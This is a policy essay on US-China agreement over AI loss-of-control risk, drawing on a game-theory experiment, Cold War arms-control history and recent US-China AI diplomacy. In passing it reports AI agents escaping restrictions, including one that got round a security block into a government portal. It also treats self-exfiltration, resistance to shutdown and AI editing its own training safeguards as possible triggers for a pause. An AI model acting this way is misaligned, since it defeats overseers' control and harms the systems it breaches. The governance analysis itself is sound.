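Two governments that feared escape equally might still not know how much automation was safe. AI might remain under control when it does 90% of the research and escape at 95%, or the danger might begin much earlier. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment on this kind of problem. They had climate change in mind but didn't mention it to the participants, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

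The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and another ten at €1 apiece, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. They played five practice rounds with changing partners and then one round for real money.

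In other versions, a computerised spinning wheel decided the size of the loss, the number of chips needed to avoid it, or both. The loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20 and the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Ten groups played each version:

| Version | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold both known | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
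| Loss uncertain | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold for triggering it ruined cooperation. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. Students in these 20 groups had pledged slightly more than the others, but 82% of those who were uncertain only about the threshold, and 75% of those who were uncertain about both, gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, and the two failures each happened because one person gave far less.

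The students' incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15 and the return on the withheld chips, so keeping the promise is better. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth about €0.15 to the student who gives the chip, plus the usual €0.05 return, but each chip after a student's first ten costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student wants the others to give it.

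A vague red line on AI research could fail in the same way. Suppose both governments agree to stay well short of the level of automation at which AI might escape, but neither knows what that level is. Each step towards full automation gives the state that takes it a definite advantage and adds only a little to a danger both share. Both could sincerely promise restraint and then go a bit further than they promised. If the experiment is any guide, they would do better to agree on an exact limit that both found believable than to agree on how bad an escape would be.

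Governments might not need to know the threshold exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that, in theory, cooperation should succeed below a certain level of uncertainty about the threshold and fail above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, a student's last expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips, compared with 100 in the experiment. An uncertain threshold is also better than none, according to the review of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Governments that knew only that a dangerous level existed might therefore still be more careful than governments that hadn't thought about it.

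States differ from these students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. Two governments deal with each other for decades and can punish broken promises, while the students were ten strangers who played once for small sums. But the students were equals who could see everyone's pledges, and none of them could gain a lasting advantage over the others by giving less. A government that breaks an agreement on AI might gain so much power that its rival never gets a chance to punish it.

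The students also all knew the same odds, and accepted that a threshold existed, that a fair spin of the wheel would set it and that crossing it would cost at least €10. A control optimist may think that AI research has no dangerous threshold, or that engineers will move it out of reach before anyone gets there. To test a red line between an optimist and a pessimist, Barrett and Dannenberg would have had to give half of each group reason to doubt what they were told about the threshold.

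## Cold War cases of disagreement about a shared danger

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had to set rules for nuclear weapons while disagreeing, or thinking they disagreed, about how those weapons might destroy both countries. They argued about missile defence, whether anyone could win a nuclear war, and later what such a war would do to the climate. Researchers can now use archives and interviews to compare some of what each side said with what it privately believed.

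### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the mid-1960s many American scientists thought such systems would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. They reasoned that if one side built ABMs, the other would build more missiles to get through, and the first would then want more ABMs. The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in a test in 1961 and was building defences around Moscow. Its leaders said publicly that they saw nothing wrong with a weapon that protected people.

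US defense secretary Robert McNamara tried to change Soviet leaders' minds over lunch on 23 June 1967, during President Lyndon Johnson's meeting with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Read's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that he would discuss only the whole arms race, and complained about a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defences. Two days later, Johnson kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want limits on defences alone, and said he saw little hope for disarmament during the Vietnam War.

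Kosygin had already argued about limiting missile defences four months earlier in London, with the British prime minister and foreign secretary. In the usual version of the story, the argument was new to the Soviet leaders, and the Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes them as "baffled" that limiting defences could ever be a good thing. According to an American official's notes on the British record, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin called the case against ABMs "obscurantism and misanthropy" and objected to a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But he said he "fully understood" that defences on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other. He expected governments that gave up ABMs to spend the savings on missiles, and he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. He added that he did not want to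 develop ABMs, because they were very costly.

Kosygin therefore accepted much of McNamara's reasoning but rejected the conclusion. His moral objection may well have been sincere, but it also suited the Soviet Union, which, as he told the British, was doing more work on missile defence than the United States.

Moscow had been exploring limits in private for more than a year. Roland Timerbaev, then a diplomat in the Soviet foreign ministry, describes this in *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023). From January 1964 American officials and scientists kept approaching Soviet contacts about giving up ABMs, and Timerbaev's superior had him collect the messages. In late 1965 or early 1966 he took them to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who proposed that the government work out a position. An eminent scientist behind the Soviet ABM programme then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times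 to ask how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to sound out the Americans on limiting ABMs and offensive weapons together. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, was unenthusiastic about combining them. Fifteen months later, at Glassboro, McNamara proposed limits on both, but Kosygin was reluctant.

Timerbaev wrote his memoir decades afterwards, and it flatters his own department. But an August 1967 letter from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, supports him on the main point. In the letter, now in the National Security Archive's collection, Thompson reported a talk with Dobrynin that revealed a long debate inside the Soviet government. Dobrynin complained that opponents of a deal could produce technical arguments no diplomat could dispute. He also thought McNamara should have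 made his case to Kosygin alone, since the large audience had inhibited him. Thompson pointed out that the lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished.

Washington was divided too. The *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) list ABMs among five major issues that McNamara and the military chiefs could not agree on. A month later, Johnson heard from outside scientists, including Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967).

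The American and Soviet governments announced in July 1968 that they would negotiate, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until late 1969. In May 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two limited sites. They cut the limit to one site each in 1974.

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler gives scientists much of the credit. He argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim, worked out the theory of arms control. The US government then adopted the theory as its basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met, much as Chinese and Western scientists now meet at IDAIS. The American engineer Jack Ruina and physicist Murray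 Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament met for ten years from 1965.

Some of this clearly reached Moscow, because Timerbaev's file recorded approaches to Soviet scholars who attended Pugwash. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also came to rely on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in ABMs. But the argument itself can't explain the change between 1967 and 1972, since Kosygin could already recite it in London.

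Cost and technical weakness probably explain more. In August 1970 the CIA noted that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for Moscow's defences, probably because they realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust those defences. The United States was also about to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads, which would make defence harder. Adler's own notes list further Soviet motives, including fear of America's technical lead, a wish for official recognition of equality with the United States, and a hope of saving money.

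American motives were also self-interested. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) shows from declassified papers that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted an American ABM system, partly as a bargaining chip. In May 1969 Kissinger advised that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. But Congress was reluctant to pay for a system, and in August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate over funding.

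Nixon and Kissinger also misjudged what the Soviets wanted. Nixon thought they would insist on a system that could stop small attacks from third countries. In April 1970 his negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. The White House may have expected Moscow to refuse, as Burr reads the evidence, but the Soviets were interested. The administration then worried that Congress would hear of it and lose its remaining enthusiasm for funding ABMs. By June 1972 Kissinger was making the scientists' argument to Congress, that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to build missiles.

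Scientists' arguments seem to have mattered more in Washington than in Moscow. Worries about the arms race and doubts about whether ABMs would work made Congress reluctant to fund them, which left Nixon with little to trade. In Moscow, scientists helped put the question on the agenda, but Soviet leaders probably accepted limits because the defences were expensive and worked poorly. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because George W. Bush's administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

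### Whether anyone could win a nuclear war

The ABM Treaty left both countries open to destruction. Many Americans thought this would keep the peace if Soviet leaders also believed a nuclear war would ruin them. In July 1977 Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, argued in the magazine *Commentary* that Soviet strategists rejected the idea of "mutual suicide" and thought the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war and survive as a viable society. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson (1977), he predicted that the Soviets would overtake the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

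Critics sometimes accused Pipes of saying that Moscow wanted a war. He replied in the *New York Review of Books* (Pipes 1979) that Soviet leaders did not want one and hoped to reach their global aims without it. His claim was about what they expected to happen if war came. He was also a prominent member of Team B, a group of outside experts who examined the CIA's secret evidence and reached the same conclusion. Several of its members later joined the Reagan administration.

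They had reasons to read the evidence this way. Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war, the government built shelters, and its factories produced enormous numbers of missiles. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* recounts that Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", but these were public statements. A text from the Hoover Institution holds that after Glassboro Moscow worked hard to convince Americans that it thought about strategy as they did. If so, what Soviet officers wrote for one another was a better guide to Soviet thinking than what their leaders told foreigners.

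As the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers could ask those officers directly. In 1995, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull produced a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with retired commanders, analysts and weapons designers. Much of its content appears in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a thesis that uses the same interviews, and in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

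The interviews contradict Pipes on the central point. In 1968 a Soviet defence ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology still held that survival was possible, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. In 1972 Brezhnev took part in an exercise that began with a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, remembered that Brezhnev's hand trembled when officers gave him a real button to press in reply, and that he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said no political leader joined another nuclear exercise before 1990.

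Outsiders had also misread Soviet preparations. The Soviets did plan for pre-emption, meaning an attack on American missiles just before the Americans could launch them. Fear was much of the reason, but Team B took the planning as a sign of confidence. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a scientific committee of the Soviet missile forces, calculated that after a full American attack the country could launch only 2% of its missiles. Another institute put the figure at 10%. A general who believed either number would have had good reason to want to fire first.

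American analysts also misread the size of the Soviet missile arsenal as a sign of what the high command intended. The defence industry often produced weapons the armed forces hadn't asked for. One factory director pressed the defence minister to take a few dozen extra missiles. When the minister asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" The minister took them. At one point the Soviet Union had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service, partly because its leaders didn't like to disappoint the competing design bureaus.

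Soviet officers made the same sort of mistake about the United States. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together under fairly thin cover, and concluded that such vulnerable missiles must be for a first strike. Virtually everyone Hines asked said he had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Documents from the time support their recollection. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike.

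The interviews have weaknesses. They took place as the Soviet Union was collapsing or after it had collapsed, when men who had planned for nuclear war had good reason to remember themselves as reluctant. The men contradicted one another about whether their country had ever deployed the "Dead Hand", a system for launching missiles automatically if the leadership was dead. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, wasn't entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much power. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former military analyst, took the heavy spending on shelters and supplies as a sign that the political leaders would have entered a nuclear war under some circumstances.

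Not all Americans made Pipes's mistake. Hines found that most specialists thought Moscow wanted to avoid nuclear war but would try to win if one started. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* likewise describes the Soviet effort to survive and defeat the enemy as partly a way to prevent war. Some American officials made the opposite error from Team B by playing down the chance that the Soviets would launch a pre-emptive attack. In a crisis, that error might have been more dangerous, because American preparations that seemed prudent in Washington could have provoked such an attack.

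Hines worked in this community in the 1980s and describes how the argument distorted everyone's judgement. Colleagues were saying that Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually. To counter this, he stressed how well the Soviets were preparing to fight without them. Officials then cited him as evidence that Moscow planned to start a conventional war. He writes that both sides of the debate attacked each other less vigorously than they attacked anyone who called the evidence ambiguous.

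The treaty immediately at stake was SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Someone who believed Pipes would expect Moscow to use any treaty to gain an edge in a war it thought it could win. The Senate never ratified SALT II, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason for that, and both countries still broadly kept to its limits for several years.

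### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued in the journal *Science* that a large nuclear war might also freeze the countries that fought it. Smoke from burning cities could block most sunlight for weeks and lower temperatures over land to between −15 and −25°C, an effect they called nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran a climate model that year and also found severe cooling. The two results weren't fully independent, because Aleksandrov had worked in the United States and adapted an American model.

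Soviet military analysts may have considered nuclear winter before American scientists did. Tsygichko told Hines that the analysts had discussed the idea, though not under that name, years before the Americans published. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet models of a war in central Europe predicted an ecological disaster if the two sides used just 20% of the nuclear weapons deployed there.

Nuclear winter is a purer example of a shared danger than anything McNamara and Kosygin discussed. If a country struck first and suffered no retaliation, its people might still starve. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to hold back that didn't depend on the enemy's threats, as would a government that feared its own AI.

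Danilevich described one case in which this reasoning seems to have worked. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro was urging Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, possibly including nuclear strikes. Soviet experts went to explain the ecological effects on Cuba of bombing the United States, and Castro stopped pressing. This account rests on one general's memory. The case also involved a small country very close to the targets, whose leader didn't have to trust an enemy's scientists.

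The superpowers were harder to persuade. Sagan proposed cutting arsenals below the level that might trigger a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two countries had tens of thousands. But nobody knew how many cities would burn or how much smoke they would produce. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model, found much milder cooling, and judged the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely. Governments faced much the same problem as the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment who didn't know where catastrophe began.

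Each government used the research on nuclear winter to support its existing position. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the science was very uncertain and that, if anything, it supported existing policy, including missile defence. Soviet officials publicised the findings in their campaign against American weapons while their own stockpile kept growing. Neither government adopted a limit on weapons based on the predicted climate effects. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, said years later that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He probably meant it, but he also needed to rescue the Soviet economy and already disliked nuclear weapons, so it is hard to attribute any particular treaty to the climate models.

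### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases suggest that two governments can agree on a rule without agreeing about the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty for different reasons, and Danilevich insisted that the Soviet Union never came to see its own vulnerability as desirable. A shared belief also didn't always produce a rule. Leaders in both countries privately thought a nuclear war would be catastrophic, but they kept building weapons for another two decades. So Washington and Beijing might be able to agree on some limits to automated AI research without sharing a fear of losing control, as long as each had another reason to want those limits.

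Public statements were a poor guide to belief, and not always in the direction a suspicious reader would expect. Kosygin publicly opposed limits on ABMs after his own government had privately asked about them. Brezhnev was apparently telling the truth when he called nuclear war madness. Pipes was misled by texts that Soviet officers wrote for one another. People who trust Chinese Party journals more than Xi's speeches abroad, because foreigners aren't the intended readers, could make the same mistake. Insiders also repeat what their ideology or job requires. *Qiushi*'s description of AI as a tool that will always serve people may reveal as little about private beliefs as the promises of victory in Soviet manuals did.

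The missile factories suggest that a country can also misread a rival's conduct. A Chinese province that builds data centres to meet an adoption target, or an American company that automates research to please investors, could look from abroad like part of a national bid for dominance.

The biggest difference from AI is that nobody had to be persuaded that nuclear weapons destroy cities. The world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the United States and the Soviet Union had each tested hundreds of bombs, so the officers who told Brezhnev about 80 million deaths were extrapolating from measurements. Irreversible loss of control over AI is still a forecast. OpenAI's agents did escape their restrictions and break into Hugging Face, but people regained control, and a control optimist can take that as evidence that engineers will cope. Nuclear winter is the closest nuclear case in this respect,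 because it is also a forecast, and each government found enough uncertainty in it to carry on as before.

The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up much less in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences than governments would by stopping automated AI research. A nationwide missile defence was very expensive and probably wouldn't have worked. Automated research already works well enough to make companies money, and the better it works, the more a government would sacrifice by stopping. Stopping it would also be harder to verify, because a data centre running automated research looks much like one serving chatbots, while satellites can photograph the large radars and launchers that a nationwide missile defence needs.

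American and Soviet officials also had more time. They signed a treaty over eight years after the first approaches about ABMs, whereas OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

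## What the two governments have managed to agree

Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any limits on automated AI research. Their AI agreements mostly concern weapons, misuse and how to talk to each other when something goes wrong. These agreements are useful evidence of where beliefs overlap, because negotiators had to find words that both leaders could accept. However, leaders with quite different beliefs could accept some of the same wording.

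### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". No later text that both governments have accepted describes loss of control so directly. But the declaration commits its signatories only to more research and meetings, and Joe Biden's administration signed it, not Donald Trump's.

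Biden and Xi Jinping agreed two weeks later to hold government talks on AI. Diplomats met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed technological risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A US-China AI 'turning point'?", 2026), a review by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had complained about American restrictions.

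That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement about nuclear weapons is the most specific thing the two countries have agreed about AI. It was probably easy to accept, because even a president who trusted AI completely would want to decide personally whether to start a nuclear war, so it doesn't show that either leader feared losing control of AI in general.

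### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had run the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators took over this time. Fudan University's review suggests this was because the trade teams already met often, and it predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls as a result of the change.

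On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence of its text. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

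*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. But on the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI must develop "always under human control". Roytburg says the phrase echoed speeches at the UN Security Council the day before, though Xi had already used it in Shanghai in July.

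Trump sounds quite different in the Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), where he tells Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and cooperate more. So Trump and the Chinese readout each attributed their own side's view, or something close to it, to the other side. Politeness or bargaining could explain both, but an official who relied on either account would be badly misinformed about what the other side believes.

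The two governments then published almost identical sentences saying they had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

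The two governments couldn't agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

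China's account of the meeting on 19 November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), includes only one sentence on AI from Xi, who called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's *anquan* (safety or security) risks and keep it always under human control. Trump listed "superintelligence" as a field for cooperation, after farm products and energy. The account does not mention model testing, guardrails or military decisions.

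American officials described more. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the interview, one that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second, narrower version would allow an AI to choose targets in a small operation.

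Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may have fairly summarised something Xi said during the talks, or he may have stretched Xi's general remark about human control into a military pledge.

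Here are the two accounts of each meeting. For Shenzhen, the American column relies on what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
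| September: reporting | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| September: Trump's wishes | AI left "exactly where it is" | More dialogue and cooperation on AI |
| November: human control | A person involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |
| November: guardrails | "Joint guardrails" agreed | No mention |

Having a person involved doesn't guarantee much by itself. CCTV recounts a September CNN report that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the intelligence report again and found that AI had helped to write it. The officer caught the mistake, but the analyst, who was also human, had passed it on.

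### Whether the dialogue has met

The two governments have held one round of the dialogue if the New York talks count, as China's commerce ministry says they do. It is less clear whether the November round took place. On 24 November a caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. The caption accompanied an essay by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), who wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session, though either could say that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange. Trump and Xi have another chance to talk in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

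It is also unclear whether the incident channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was, but in November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

In June an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data ran into a security block, found a way round it and got into a government portal. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. An American official might call this a company's security failure in a friendly country and see no reason to tell Beijing, while a Chinese official might call it an AI escaping its limits, which is presumably the kind of incident the channel is for.

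Some Chinese negotiators apparently want to settle this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It proposes that the two sides first decide what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't report them. Bessent's proposal covered national security incidents, which could mean only hacking, whereas the Chinese version explicitly includes models that escape. However, a social media account can't commit the Chinese government to this proposal.

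### Shared words, different meanings

Misuse, military decisions and incidents keep coming up. In September Xi proposed guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI. Misuse was also one of the concerns at Bletchley and an American complaint in Geneva. None of the three subjects requires believing that AI will become hard to control. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable can still worry about terrorists using chatbots, want generals to make the decisions and expect software to fail occasionally.

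Human control also recurs in the joint texts, but only as a general aim. None of them forbids an AI from designing its successor, requires a person to approve each step, or limits the share of research that AI may do.

Experts in unofficial talks have gone further than their governments. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a limit on AI self-improvement. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run Track II talks on AI and national security since 2019, and their participants compiled a glossary of AI terms. The need for a glossary suggests that even specialists who had met for years couldn't assume they shared a vocabulary. The two countries' leaders are further behind, since they don't share a name for the technology.

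A glossary can prevent some misunderstandings, such as an American hearing "security" when a Chinese colleague means "safety". It can't settle how much misbehaviour amounts to "serious loss of control", because people who agree on a definition may still disagree about whether the Australian incident fits it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* therefore recommends starting with narrowly defined technical problems and leaving red lines until the two sides trust each other more. It also recommends keeping talks on export controls separate, whereas the two governments have made their trade negotiators responsible for AI.

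Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries but disagreed about how likely one is. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both governments also see AI as a way to compete. A shared red line would have to work despite this competition.

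### The same rule for different reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people often settle disputes by accepting the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. He called these incompletely theorized agreements. For example, two people can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one because she believes nature has value in itself and the other because the species might yield a medicine.

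Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a broad principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. "AI must stay under human control" is an agreement of this kind. A red line requires agreement on particular cases, whatever people think of the principle.

One possible rule would require a named company official to approve each training run for a new frontier model, and forbid any AI to change the safeguards on its own training. People who doubt that advanced AI can be controlled would want this rule to prevent an escape. Beijing might want it because the Party likes to know whom to hold responsible, and Washington because a model that rewrites its own safeguards is easier for a spy to corrupt. The Lima statement and the ABM Treaty worked in roughly this way, with each side agreeing for its own reasons.

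Such a rule lasts only while each side has its own reason to keep it. If Washington accepted the rule purely to stop spies and then found an easier way to stop them, it would have little reason to keep slowing its companies down. The rule has to be one that optimists about controlling AI don't mind much, so it will probably be weaker than pessimists think necessary. It would also have the same loophole as the IDAIS red line, because an official could approve everything.

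### A trigger based on conduct

The two governments could instead define the red line by what a laboratory does. They would then only have to agree on whether a laboratory had crossed it, even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The line might forbid connecting a frontier model to the live internet during training, or letting one system propose, test and approve changes to its successor. If a laboratory in one country did either, the other government could demand an explanation through the incident channel, then demand an inspection, and finally impose an agreed penalty.

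Whether people still choose the experiments matters most, but it is harder to observe from outside than some other conduct. The records that would show it are inside the laboratory, mixed in with its most valuable secrets.

According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check each other's commitments. Inspectors could practise on a rule nobody minds before enforcing one that requires countries to give up a great deal. This is sensible, but it takes time, and checking a ban on biological weapons wouldn't teach inspectors much about how to recognise automated research.

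### A conditional pause

Under a conditional pause, both countries would continue AI research but promise now to stop for a fixed period if a specified warning sign appeared. The sign might be a model that copies itself out of its laboratory and resists attempts to shut it down.

A promise to pause if a warning sign appears suits parties that disagree, because each estimates the cost from its own beliefs. Suppose a pause would cost each country 40 units. An optimist who sees only a 2% chance that the sign will ever appear expects the promise to cost 0.8. A pessimist who puts the chance at 20%, and thinks the pause would avert a loss of 100, expects a benefit of 20 and a cost of 8 from having to pause too. Its net gain of 12 is far more than the 0.8 needed to compensate the optimist.

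An immediate pause would fail under the same numbers, because each country would lose 40 for certain and even the pessimist expects to gain only 20 from it.

These figures are for a trigger that goes off only when there is real danger. False alarms lower everyone's payoff from the promise, especially the optimist's, because the optimist expects nearly every alarm to be false. The next table uses the same payoffs for a trigger that never misses a real danger. In that table, the optimist also gets no benefit from the pause.

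| Chance of a false alarm when there is no danger | Optimist's expected cost | Pessimist's expected gain after its own costs | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 12 | Yes |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 20% | 8.6 | 5.6 | No |

The pessimist can no longer afford to compensate the optimist once the false alarm rate passes about 16%.

An optimist that readily promises to pause may not want to keep the promise. Once the trigger goes off, pausing would mean a loss of 40, not the 0.8 it expected when it promised. Suppose it accepts that a real escape would mean a loss of 100 and that a pause would prevent one. With a 10% false alarm rate, the alarm raises its estimate of the danger from 2% to only about 17%. It would then expect the pause to prevent a loss of 17, which is less than the 40 it would lose by pausing, so it would want to break its promise. With a 1% false alarm rate, the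 same alarm would raise its estimate to about 67%, and it would want to pause even if it hadn't promised to. The optimist would want to keep its promise if the false alarm rate is below about 3%. So governments might do better to choose a rare and unmistakable trigger than a sensitive one, even if the sensitive one would give more warning.

### What could go wrong

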